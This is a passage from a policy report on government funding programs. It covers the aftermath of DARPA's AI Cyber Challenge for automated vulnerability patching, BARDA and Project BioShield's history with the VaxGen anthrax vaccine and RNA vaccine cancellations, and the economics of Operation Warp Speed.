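These are good results for tools that were research prototypes a year earlier, and a fix in a widely used project eventually reaches the many products that contain it. But the figures count projects the teams examined, not developers who run the tools themselves. The teams have far fewer outside customers. Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some organizations did not see how the tools would work in their setting, some thought their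 own staff were sufficient, and others were interested but could not get permission. The most successful partnership was between Trail of Bits and the US health department, on medical devices.

Finding a flaw and writing a patch may also take less time than installing the patch. At the ceremony, deputy health secretary Jim O'Neill said that patching a flaw takes an average of 491 days in health care, against 60 to 90 days in most industries, CyberScoop reported. A system that writes a patch in 45 minutes does little to shorten the months a hospital needs to test and install it on machines it cannot switch off.

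DARPA's budget didn't reflect this. The $1.4 million was about a twentieth of the money it had already offered for building the systems. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, the agency's $20 million contribution covered both prizes and help with transition, so the total for deployment may have been larger. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organizers of future competitions work with open-source developers from the start to plan how the systems will be put to use, and add a category for systems that run cheaply on a single machine. Requiring each system to run on an ordinary computer would have cost DARPA very little and might have saved much of the later work on OSS-CRS.

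### How general AI models have overtaken the winners

Teams built the finalist systems around the AI models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so the results reflect that year's technology. General AI models have since overtaken those systems at finding flaws. In June 2026, dozens of Trail of Bits engineers began working with open-source developers and newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. The seven finalists had taken about seven months to find the 83 flaws that DARPA paid for. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because many bugs are not security flaws and the engineers did much of the work.

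Models have improved again since June. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it designed to find and patch flaws, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking skills. That test covers more than finding flaws, but the result shows how quickly a demanding benchmark can become too easy.

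The special-purpose systems did not have a huge lead even in 2025. The two standalone agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, one of them taken from Atlantis, together patched 36 of the 63 planted flaws, compared with 43 for all seven finalists combined. The agents patched nine flaws that no finalist had patched, though they had an easier job because they worked in a laboratory without dozens of other tasks competing for time.

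Some finalists argue that their tools remain the better choice for organizations with little money. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model and find only minor bugs. His warning about uncontrolled spending is fair, though Trail of Bits makes one of the alternatives. The finalists' systems also depend on commercial models, and a newer model can replace an older one inside them. The code around the model, which proves that a flaw is real, tests the patch and stops when the budget runs out, is likely to last longer.

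The prize therefore probably did little to advance the models, which AI companies were improving for their own reasons. ARIA reached a similar conclusion about its £18 million competition and cancelled it. DARPA's funding produced the checking tools, a public set of test cases and seven experienced teams, several of which are still repairing widely used software.

A sponsor running such a prize today could award more of the money for the last steps. Open-source projects publish their changes, so a judge can easily see whether developers have accepted a patch, and FuzzingBrain's record of 36 fixes from 62 flaws is already a score of this kind. Teams might respond by flooding developers with patches, so the sponsor would need to keep the penalty for wrong submissions and might also have to pay developers to review them. Shortly before Diecks announced OSS-CRS, the team behind it checked 630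 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20 to 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic test.

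## Large programs with a government buyer: BARDA and Project BioShield

A company developing an anthrax vaccine needs animal studies, human trials, a factory and years of work with regulators, and governments are almost the only buyers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has estimated that a vaccine costs $500 million to $1.2 billion to develop, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), and the work may take 15 years. The United States first tried to attract companies by promising to buy what they made. When that went badly, it began paying for much more of the development as well.

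### Project BioShield's promise to buy

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to several US addresses. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. Congress responded with the Project BioShield Act of 2004, which authorized ten years of funding for countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The program had $5.6 billion, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). The money was reserved for the program, so companies did not have to worry that a later Congress would spend it on something else.

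Before a Project BioShield purchase, the Department of Homeland Security had to state in writing that a germ or substance was a material threat to the country. Homeland Security and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then jointly recommended the purchase, which the president had to approve. HHS could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected the product to be licensed. The contract fixed a price and a quantity, but HHS paid only when a product that met the requirements arrived in the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of emergency medicines. If the company failed to deliver in time, HHS could cancel and pay nothing.

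Under these terms, the company knew it would have a customer at a fixed price. But it still carried the whole risk that the product would fail, and it had to pay for the trials and the factory years before HHS paid for anything.

### VaxGen's anthrax vaccine

The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, but it took six doses over 18 months and a booster every year. In September 2002 the government's infectious disease research institute, NIAID, hired two companies, VaxGen in the United States and Avecia in Britain, to develop a vaccine that needed no more than three doses, and reimbursed their costs. NIAID backed two because vaccine candidates often fail, and GAO thought this was sensible.

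In November 2004 HHS ordered 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine from VaxGen for $877.5 million, or $11.70 a dose, in the first and largest BioShield award. The company had to deliver the first 25 million doses within two years, although it was at least a year from finishing mid-stage trials and was still testing whether the vaccine would keep in storage.

The two sides disagreed widely on how likely this was to work. The table shows the contract's expected value for each estimate GAO collected, before subtracting the cost of making any vaccine.

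| Who made the estimate | Chance of success | Average value of the $877.5 million contract |
|---|---|---|
| An HHS official | 80 to 90% | $702 to $790 million |
| Industry experts, for a vaccine at this stage | 30% | $263 million |
| A senior VaxGen official | 10 to 15% | $88 to $132 million |

VaxGen signed anyway, because it was counting on HHS to relax the schedule. In May 2006, HHS gave the company two more years to begin deliveries. But that November the FDA put VaxGen's next trial on hold, because the company's data did not show that the vaccine would remain stable. VaxGen missed its December deadline for starting the trial, and HHS cancelled the contract the next day.

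### Why the promise was not enough

Stability problems are common in vaccine development, and a large drug company could have put a whole department to work on this one. VaxGen never had more than 120 employees, and its chief scientist left at a critical time. Its $877.5 million contract made almost no provision for extra development work, so VaxGen had to pay for that work from its own small resources or persuade investors to do so. The contract would have been poor security for a loan if VaxGen expected to fail to deliver the vaccine.

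NIAID had been paying for development, but the order disrupted that work. NIAID cancelled later steps in its contract with VaxGen to free up money for the earlier steps the company was struggling with. It also convened a panel of experts on the stability problem. NIAID officials say they offered to pay for experts to help and VaxGen declined, but VaxGen says NIAID refused to fund the work the panel recommended.

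VaxGen also signed its contract before the standard it had to meet was settled, which is risky for a company that gets paid only for meeting it. HHS had agreed to accept an unlicensed vaccine if there was enough evidence to use it in an emergency, but nobody had decided how much was enough. The FDA published draft rules on this seven months after the contract began. NIAID had assumed that a vaccine about 30% of the way to a license would do, and it read the draft as requiring 85 to 90%. HHS then bought 10 million doses of BioThrax as a stopgap. The FDA told VaxGen that doctors would use the new vaccine only after the BioThrax had run out, which made the new vaccine less urgent.

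HHS agreed with GAO's recommendations but disputed several of its findings. BioShield worked as Congress intended in one respect, because the contract did not require HHS to pay for vaccine it never received. But after two years the country still had no better vaccine, and other biotechnology companies doubted that the government could say clearly what it wanted.

Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract* points out that BioShield had also failed to attract the large drug companies, and that small ones like VaxGen came forward instead. One likely reason is that, at the industry experts' odds of success, the largest BioShield contract was worth about half of the FDA's lowest estimate of the cost of developing a vaccine. NIAID was covering some of that cost, but a large company probably had better uses for its scientists.

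### What BARDA added

On the day in 2006 that HHS cancelled VaxGen's contract, President Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which was meant to fix Project BioShield. The law allowed HHS to pay a company up to half the value of a BioShield contract as it met agreed milestones, before it delivered anything. Under those terms, VaxGen could have received up to $439 million before delivery. The law also created BARDA, which could pay directly for the late stages of development.

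BARDA typically commits a modest sum for a first stage of work, called the base period, and keeps options to pay for more. An option gives the government the right, but not the obligation, to buy further work or doses on agreed terms. BARDA initially committed only about 6% of the possible total in its Zika vaccine award to Moderna, for example. This structure limits the taxpayer's losses on a weak candidate, but it also makes the headline value of a BARDA contract a poor guide to what the company will receive.

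BARDA also provides the kind of expertise VaxGen lacked. Companies can use its network of laboratories equipped to work with dangerous germs and get help from its statisticians and trial specialists. BARDA can use other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts the Pentagon uses for prototypes, and it has a partner that invests in companies on its behalf. Companies can propose projects through a standing invitation, which BARDA amended for the seventh time in March 2026 (BARDA's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026)).

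As a result, the government now pays for many failures, as any push funder does. That seems a fair trade for countermeasures, since under the 2004 arrangement VaxGen went without the money and failed anyway. However, milestone payments would not have settled what the FDA wanted from VaxGen or made the target of 25 million doses in two years realistic.

### From the first award to the stockpile

Two vaccines together show the path a product takes. Moderna's H5 bird flu vaccine had a recent BARDA contract but got only partway, while Ervebo, the Ebola vaccine, has gone nearly all the way with money from several parts of the US government. The bird flu figures come from CIDRAP's *HHS cancels funding for Moderna's candidate H5 avian flu and pandemic vaccines*. The stockpile figures come from the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), a budget plan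 by ASPR, the HHS preparedness office that houses BARDA.

| Stage | Moderna's bird flu vaccine | Ervebo |
|---|---|---|
| First US money | $176 million base award, July 2024 | $9.7 million over the six years before the 2014 epidemic |
| Larger award for later stages | $590 million, January 2025 | $119 million in the three years from 2014 |
| FDA approval | Not reached; HHS ended the funding in May 2025 | Late 2019 |
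| Purchase with BioShield money | Not reached | Yes |
| Stockpile takes over purchases | Not reached | Planned for fiscal 2027, at $49.7 million a year |

The bird flu awards were to pay for both development and purchase, so Moderna would not have needed to find a buyer after its trials. In May 2025, Moderna reported encouraging early results from 300 healthy adults. The next step would have been the late-stage work that the January award covered.

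The last row is important because BARDA uses BioShield money to buy only the first supplies of a product, sometimes before approval. After approval, the Strategic National Stockpile is supposed to take over and use its own budget to replace doses as they expire. Like transitions from DARPA to the military services, this one depends on the second organization's budget. For Ervebo, the transition is due about eight years after approval.

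### What the money has produced

BARDA-supported products had received 56 FDA approvals, licenses and clearances by December 2020. ASPR counted 86 by January 2024 and 110 by March 2026. This steady rate of 10 or 11 a year is a strong record for products that mostly struggle to find private buyers.

The count is of regulatory decisions, though, so a new vaccine and a laboratory test each count once. FDA's *FY 2025 MCM Program Update*, which covers all countermeasures and not only BARDA's, lists 25 cleared COVID-19 tests in a single year. One of its highlights for pandemic flu was permission to use an existing drug, Xofluza, in people exposed to the virus but not yet ill. The count also doesn't show how many products would have reached the market without BARDA. BARDA's support probably makes a large difference for a smallpox drug and a much smaller one for a flu test that clinics would buy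 anyway.

ASPR does not give a typical time from first award to approval. In 2007, GAO's experts estimated that a vaccine at VaxGen's stage was five to eight years from completion. Ervebo took about 11 years from its first US funding to approval, even though an epidemic sped up its development. Publishing the dates of first award and approval for each product would take BARDA very little effort and make it much easier to compare BARDA with other funders.

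Fewer products have reached the stockpile's own budget. Two moved there in fiscal 2025, a botulism antitoxin and the anthrax treatment Anthim. ASPR expects up to 11 more by 2029, including Ervebo, two Ebola treatments, a smallpox vaccine and Cyfendus, a newer anthrax vaccine. The plan's text gives the cost of moving and replenishing all these products as $854 million, but its amounts for individual products total $2.8 billion over five years. The smaller figure is close to the projected cost of a single year from 2027 on.

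Congress gave the stockpile $1 billion for fiscal 2026, according to ASPR (2026). If funding stayed at that level, the 13 products would use 78% of the stockpile's budget in 2027 and 95% in 2029, not counting antibiotics, flu drugs or nerve agent antidotes. ASPR warns that products with no commercial market may disappear if the stockpile can't afford them, and the government would then lose what it spent on developing them.

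### A need of $66.9 billion

ASPR and three other HHS agencies estimate that they need $66.9 billion for countermeasures over fiscal years 2025 to 2029. Funding at the level the president proposed for 2026 would leave them $33.5 billion short, about half of the estimated need. BARDA accounts for $27.9 billion of the gap.

Congress then gave BARDA and the stockpile more than the president had proposed. Keeping funding at the 2026 amounts Congress approved would reduce the gap to about $31 billion. The table compares BARDA's three accounts with its stated need, using budget figures from ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*.

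| Fiscal year, millions of dollars | BARDA development | BioShield purchases | Pandemic flu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, final | 1,015 | 825 | 308 | 2,148 |
| 2026, approved by Congress | 1,050 | 850 | 308 | 2,208 |
| 2027, requested by the president | 654 | 725 | 308 | 1,687 |
| 2027, ASPR's estimate of need | | | | 13,735 |

The administration thus asked Congress for 12% of what its own preparedness office thinks BARDA needs in 2027. Unlike the request, the estimate of need doesn't account for the government's other expenses. It is the agencies' professional judgment of what full preparation would cost. The plan shows no outside review of the estimate, and the agencies that made it would receive the money.

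Even the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition, asked Congress for much less than the stated need in May 2026, requesting $1.4 billion for BARDA and $1 billion for BioShield. Lobbyists ask for what they might get, so the request doesn't measure need either, but it suggests that even the industry doesn't expect BARDA's budget to reach $13.7 billion. The stated need is more useful as a guide to priorities. Pandemic flu is the most expensive threat on the list, at $15.65 billion over the five years.

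### Yearly budgets, single suppliers and lists of threats

BioShield's original funding ran out in 2013, and the program has since depended on annual appropriations. A company that expects to spend eight years on a product now needs a favorable budget in each of those years. This brings back some of the uncertainty that the dedicated fund had removed, and it matters most to companies with no other customers.

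Congress has funded these programs fairly reliably. BioShield received an average of $560 million a year in its first decade and $850 million in 2026, although inflation has absorbed much of the increase. For 2026 Congress gave BARDA's three accounts 24% more than the president had proposed. Some of the pandemic flu money has no expiry date, so BARDA can carry it over from year to year. Extending that rule to more of its budget would help companies without requiring Congress to spend more.

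Reliance on a few suppliers is harder to fix. When VaxGen failed, the United States was left with one licensed anthrax vaccine from one manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions. HHS had bought 10 million doses from Emergent by 2006 and soon bought another 10 million. A fire or contamination at the company could have cut off the entire supply, and Emergent had a strong position when negotiating prices. HHS was partly responsible, because NIAID had deliberately funded two new vaccines but HHS placed its whole order with one of the companies.

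Keeping a second supplier is expensive when the government is the only buyer. ASPR's plan includes $100 million for each of two Ebola treatments in 2029. Keeping both doubles the cost for a disease that rarely reaches the United States, but a new strain might resist only one of them. BARDA is also supporting two vaccine candidates for Marburg virus and two for the Sudan species of Ebola virus. Two suppliers are probably worth paying for during development, when failure is common, but it is less clear that they are worth paying for with every finished product.

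HHS also can't use BioShield to buy a countermeasure until Homeland Security has declared the threat. By 2007 it had done so for 13 germs and diseases, among them anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola. A list of declared threats would not include an engineered germ or a new virus. ASPR acknowledges that BARDA's budget doesn't cover purchases or late-stage work for emerging diseases unless they overlap with a declared threat, pandemic flu or work that would be useful against many germs.

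This kind of preparation can be narrow. The FDA has approved Ebola vaccines and treatments only for the Zaire species. Under the July 2026 plan, BARDA would start work on countermeasures against another species, Bundibugyo, as needed during an outbreak that was already under way.

The case for the list is that a buyer can write a specification for a smallpox vaccine but not for a vaccine against an unknown germ. For unknown germs, a government can buy in advance the ability to make a vaccine quickly. ASPR now says that 65% of the five-year need is for emerging diseases and for technologies that work against many threats. But Disease X, the program Congress requires BARDA to run for unknown diseases with pandemic potential, had a budget line of $10 million in 2026, about 1% of BARDA's development money. BARDA pays for other flexible technology outside that line, so the true share is higher,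 but probably far below 65%.

### The 2025 cancellations

RNA vaccines were among the most promising of these flexible technologies, because a manufacturer can switch to a new virus by changing the genetic instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 HHS ended a total of $766 million in funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine. An HHS spokesman said that further investment was "not scientifically or ethically justifiable" and that RNA technology "remains under-tested" (WBHM's *Trump administration cancels plans to develop a bird flu vaccine*).

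On August 5, 2025 HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its work on RNA vaccines, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. The bird flu awards must have been separate, since they were worth more than that by themselves, so the two decisions together covered about $1.25 billion. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. described all 22 as terminated, but the list in the HHS announcement is more varied:

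- HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech.
- It removed the RNA work from contracts with three other companies, which kept the rest of their work.
- It rejected or cancelled proposals that had not yet become contracts, including some from Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur.
- It restructured joint projects with the Defense Department that involved AstraZeneca, Moderna and others.
- It let some projects near their end, such as those of Arcturus and Amplitude, finish in order to protect money already spent.

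HHS also told BARDA's investment partner to stop buying shares in companies for RNA projects. RNA work elsewhere in the department continued.

Kennedy justified the decision by saying that RNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He said the money would go to safer and broader vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate, and the announcement gave whole-virus vaccines as an example. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reported that the decision followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists.

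Critics thought the August decision would leave the country exposed. Former BARDA director Rick Bright had warned after the bird flu cancellation that no other country would rescue the United States if it was not ready, according to KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries that made their own vaccines got them first. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, called the decision a dangerous reversal of scientific progress.

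The critics have the stronger scientific argument. Existing COVID-19 vaccines prevent severe illness much better than they prevent infection, which is a good reason to add other vaccines to the portfolio but doesn't justify dropping a technology that a manufacturer can adapt so quickly. HHS still aims to distribute pandemic flu vaccine within 12 weeks of a declared pandemic, which is faster than it managed in 2009 with older methods.

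Stopping a project can be reasonable, as ARIA's cancelled competition showed, and BARDA's options are meant to let it drop weak candidates. But HHS ended work on a whole technology at once, including a vaccine that had just produced good early results. A developer can do little about a change of health secretary, whereas it can reduce the risk of a bad trial result by doing better science.

Because BARDA pays for work as companies do it, the companies whose contracts were cancelled lost mainly future income. Under the 2004 rules, a company whose contract was cancelled halfway would have borne all its costs up to that point. Steady appropriations did not prevent the cancellations, which happened even though Congress had not cut BARDA's budget. Even a large contract is a weak commitment if the government can end it at will, so companies will presumably ask for more money in advance the next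 time BARDA wants them to work on something controversial.

### What followed in 2026

In early August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's mFlusiva, the first RNA vaccine for seasonal flu, for adults aged 50 and over. *mRNA Reenters the Mainstream* (Trygstad, 2026) reports that it was 26.6% more effective than a standard-dose flu vaccine. For every 100 people who caught flu after the standard vaccine, about 73 did in an equally large group that received the RNA vaccine. This result is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's claim about flu.

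The approval did not restore BARDA's projects. Jeff Coller, an RNA biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Live Science (*The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine*) that he did not see the approval as a change in the administration's position. The government's own flu research has continued along the lines Kennedy described. ASPR's July plan includes further trials of a whole-virus vaccine that is meant to work against many flu strains and had completed its first human trial.

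The president's 2027 request would also cut BARDA's development money by 38% and BioShield's funding by 15%. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reported that ASPR published its $66.9 billion estimate while critics were attacking earlier cuts to preparedness, during an Ebola outbreak in Africa and soon after a hantavirus outbreak.

Moderna could bring its seasonal flu vaccine to market without BARDA because millions of people get a flu shot every year. Its bird flu vaccine has no such customers until a pandemic starts. The cancellations therefore did the most damage to the products BARDA was created to support, which only governments and charities have reason to pay for.

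## Operation Warp Speed: paying for every step at once

In 2020 the US government paid for trials, factories and finished doses of COVID-19 vaccines at the same time, before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It did this mainly through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department. BARDA usually pays for one stage of a countermeasure's development and reviews the results before deciding whether to pay for the next. Warp Speed's goal was 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. Before then, the fastest anyone had developed a new vaccine was four years, for mumps.

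| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the genetic sequence of the virus |
| March | The first US human trials begin, and HHS starts awarding development money |
| May 15 | President Trump announces Operation Warp Speed |
| July to October | The Defense Department orders 100 million doses from each of six companies |
| December 11 | The FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use |
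| December 18 | It authorizes Moderna's |
| February 27, 2021 | It authorizes Janssen's |

The first authorization came 11 months after the sequence. The program existed for only the last seven of those months, so it doesn't account for all of the speed.

### What the program changed

Companies normally develop a vaccine one stage at a time, because each stage costs more than the last and its results show whether the next is worth paying for. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that the six companies overlapped the stages. One company reviewed its mid-stage data in three weeks before moving to late-stage trials, a step that would normally have taken it six months. Every company that reached late-stage trials began them before finishing its first trials. At least half started human trials before completing certain animal studies, relying partly on data from other vaccines of the same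 type.

The companies still tested safety in small groups first. The FDA accepted a median of two months of follow-up for an emergency authorization, whereas a full license typically requires at least six. Most of the time saved came from shortening the waits between stages, which exist partly to protect the company's money.

BARDA also reserved factory capacity early. According to Pink Sheet's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed*, BARDA gave two existing partners nearly $900 million without competitive bidding because it feared that private buyers would take the capacity first. By January 2021, five of the six companies were manufacturing at commercial scale, including three that had no authorized vaccine.

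Officials picked two vaccine candidates from each of three types. Moderna and Pfizer used RNA, Janssen and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions into cells, and Novavax and Sanofi used purified protein. Only the protein type had a long record of licensed vaccines.

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, and General Gustave Perna ran the program. Before taking the job, Slaoui asked, "Is this empowered 100%?", according to 1619 Education. Their office could solve problems that would have stopped a DARPA program manager. It got the State Department to speed up visas for foreign technicians, sent Army engineers to oversee factory construction, and placed priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, which required suppliers to serve vaccine makers first.

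### The six orders

The table shows the first production orders, using figures from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). Each was for 100 million doses.

| Company | Order | When the government paid | Status in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | Authorized |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Authorized |
| Janssen | $1 billion | At milestones | Authorized |
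| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | At milestones | Late-stage results, but no US application |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | At milestones | Late-stage results from Britain only |
| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | At milestones | Late-stage trial not started |

The government also paid for development at every company except Pfizer. It had committed at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, as it bought more doses of the vaccines that worked. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the US spent $31.9 billion on the two RNA vaccines through March 2022, 92% of it on doses.

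### Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna had never sold a product when HHS awarded it $430 million in April 2020 for trials and scaling up production. In August the Defense Department ordered doses at $12.25 each and paid as Moderna met milestones. It promised $3 more per dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by the end of January 2021. Pfizer paid for its own development and agreed in July to sell doses to the government at $19.50 each. The government would have owed Pfizer nothing if its vaccine had failed.

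Moderna's development award, purchase price and bonus come to about $19.55 a dose for the first 100 million doses, almost exactly Pfizer's price. But the trials cost more than planned, and BARDA's support for them reached about $1.7 billion by March 2022. That would raise the figure to about $32 a dose, although the trials also served later doses.

By paying for development, the government also gained some control over production. The five companies other than Pfizer let officials into their factories to see production problems as they arose. Their contracts also allowed the government to have another manufacturer make the vaccine if the company stopped. Pfizer agreed to neither condition. None of the contracts let the government switch manufacturers if a company only raised its price, and in January 2023 Moderna was defending a planned increase of nearly 400% (Ramachandran, 2023, *If Left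 Unchecked*).

Pfizer, with a purchase order, and Moderna, with development money, finished a week apart. A purchase order can therefore be enough for a large company, and development money doesn't have to slow down a small one. We can't tell from this which method is better, because Pfizer could afford a huge trial, while Moderna probably could not have raised the money in time. Pfizer was also already running human trials when it signed, so the order did not cause it to start.

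Pfizer's vaccine also benefited from public support other than pull funding. Its German partner, BioNTech, received a grant of up to €375 million from the German government, and CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research led to development* quotes Lalani and colleagues' view that the vaccine depended on licensed technology from US-funded research. Both companies could also expect to sell worldwide. VaxGen had a similar pay-on-delivery contract but almost no other customers, and it failed. Pfizer's success is therefore weak evidence that such contracts would work for countermeasures that only one government would buy.

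Combining push funding, which pays development costs directly, with pull funding, which pays for success, can cost the government much less than pull funding alone while still giving companies a reason to finish. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, gives an example with five candidates that cost $1 billion each to develop and have chances of success of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. To attract the 10% candidate with pull funding alone, the government must promise $10 billion for success. If it makes every company the same offer, it should expect to pay for 1.5 successes, or $15 billion. Paying everyone's costs directly takes $5 billion. Covering 85% of costs directly and leaving 15% to a reward for success takes $6.5 billion on average. The $5 billion figure makes push funding look better than it is, because it assumes that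 officials can tell serious candidates from hopeless ones.

### Why back six candidates

If each of *n* candidates independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For six candidates with a 30% chance each, this is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%.

In practice, vaccine candidates of the same type tend to fail together, because the whole type may not suit a virus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each type has a 60% chance of suiting the virus, and that a candidate of a suitable type has a 50% chance of working. Each candidate still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works depends on how the funder spreads its candidates across types.

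| Six candidates, each with a 30% chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 88% |
| Two candidates of each of three types | 83% |
| Six candidates of one type | 59% |

With only one type, no number of extra candidates could raise the chance above 60%.

D'Souza and colleagues describe a similar exercise with the real candidates of 2020. The four most promising had a 29% chance each, which would give a 75% chance of at least one success if their failures were unrelated. But three of the four were of the same type, which lowered the chance to 63%. Replacing one of the three with an RNA vaccine, which had only a 22% chance, raised it to 66%. A funder that picks the candidates with the highest individual chances will miss this improvement.

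Each extra vaccine candidate adds less to the chance of getting a working vaccine. Some economists urged the government to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates, and the last few would each have raised that chance by less than half a percentage point. At $3.5 billion each, such a candidate is worth backing only if a working vaccine is worth more than $700 billion. That was true in 2020, but few other defenses are worth as much.

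### When to make doses before the results

At-risk manufacturing, which means making doses before trials show whether a vaccine works, is worthwhile when the chance of success times the value of the months saved exceeds the chance of failure times the money wasted. If the vaccine works, the early doses are not wasted, because the government wanted them anyway.

D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that having the program's production capacity three months earlier was worth $390 billion to the United States. A company supplying a sixth of that capacity would account for $65 billion of the benefit. If its vaccine has a 30% chance of success and the early doses cost $1.2 billion, the expected gain is $19.5 billion and the expected waste is $0.84 billion. Early production would be worthwhile even at a 2% chance of success.

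A company deciding alone would reach a different answer. If three extra months of sales earned it $60 million, its expected gain would be $18 million against the same expected waste, and it would need to be about 95% sure of success to break even. Companies therefore normally wait for approval before building capacity. The government could justify building early because it counted the benefit to everyone.

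The value per dose falls as supply grows. In the same estimate, the gain from twice as much capacity is $560 billion, so the second half of that capacity was worth less than half as much as the first.

### What the speed was worth

Estimates of the benefit are very large, but most measure the effect of the vaccines rather than of the program. D'Souza and colleagues cite 140,000 American lives saved in about the first six months and nearly $2 trillion in economic benefits, for a program that cost around $18 billion. Lalani and colleagues cite 1.1 million American deaths prevented in the first year. The periods and methods differ, but both estimates compare vaccination with no vaccination. Without the program, Americans would probably still have received Pfizer's vaccine, but later or in smaller amounts.

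The $390 billion estimate is closer to the program's own contribution, although the three months are an assumption. Even a tenth of that gain would be about twice what the program cost.

### What went wrong

The program missed its production target. In May 2020 Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January 2021.

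AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi accounted for $4.6 billion of the first $8.75 billion in orders, and none had a US authorization by the spring of 2021, when supplies became plentiful. The FDA authorized Novavax's vaccine in July 2022 and never authorized the other two. A funder backing six candidates with a 30% chance each should expect about four to fail, so these results aren't a sign of poor management. The loss of millions of Janssen doses to contamination was less excusable. It happened at a factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, where military staff were filling in for quality inspectors the company had yet to hire.

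Officials told GAO that the priority ratings were also beginning to crowd out makers of other essential medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

Vaccination, the last step, was the worst funded. By mid-January 2021, 31 million doses had arrived but health workers had given only 12 million, according to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*. GAO heard that local officials often did not know how many doses were coming or when, while the staff giving the vaccines were also treating patients and tracing contacts. The government had set aside $340 million to help states and cities prepare, less than 3% of the $12.8 billion it had awarded for the vaccines by November. It awarded $140 million of the $340 million on December 15, the day after vaccinations began. The program had also taken $700 million from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was responsible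 for working with the states on vaccination. The delay was temporary, and by late March health workers had given 82% of the doses delivered, but it came during the deadliest winter of the pandemic.

### Why it worked in 2020

Much of the science was ready before Operation Warp Speed began. Lalani and colleagues traced at least $337 million of US spending on RNA vaccine research before 2020, including DARPA's early awards. Researchers also knew from earlier work on related viruses which protein to target, and in what shape. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that did not develop an RNA vaccine as quickly, and points to the two companies' years of research and trials on other diseases. Money can shorten the last year of a long effort much more easily than it can replace the years of research before it.

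Success was also easy to measure. The FDA published the standard that vaccines had to meet, whereas VaxGen signed its contract before anyone settled how much evidence it would need. Trials also produced data quickly because the virus was spreading widely. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, Covid-19 developed in 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, which gives an effectiveness of 94%. A similar trial of an Ebola or anthrax vaccine in the United States could run for decades without a single case.

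The government was a committed buyer with emergency money, so a company with a working vaccine already had a customer. The president's support protected officials who were ordering doses that might be thrown away, but that protection later weakened. In September 2025 Trump publicly asked drug companies for data showing that the program's vaccines worked, and the National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* set out the evidence in reply. By then HHS had cancelled much of BARDA's RNA work.

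### Whether it can be repeated without an emergency

Institute for Progress' *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* argues that the program's essential features would suit many more federal projects. Issues in Science and Technology's *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed* stresses that the speed depended on suspending or ignoring some of the government's usual practices. Both can be right, because some features work without disadvantaging other projects and others don't.

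During the pandemic the FDA once produced guidance in two weeks instead of the usual year. It did this by concentrating its staff on vaccines, which it could not do for every product. Priority ratings have the same limit, since a supplier can't put every order first. A funder can at any time, though, copy the portfolio of different types, the mix of push and pull funding, and the published standard for success.

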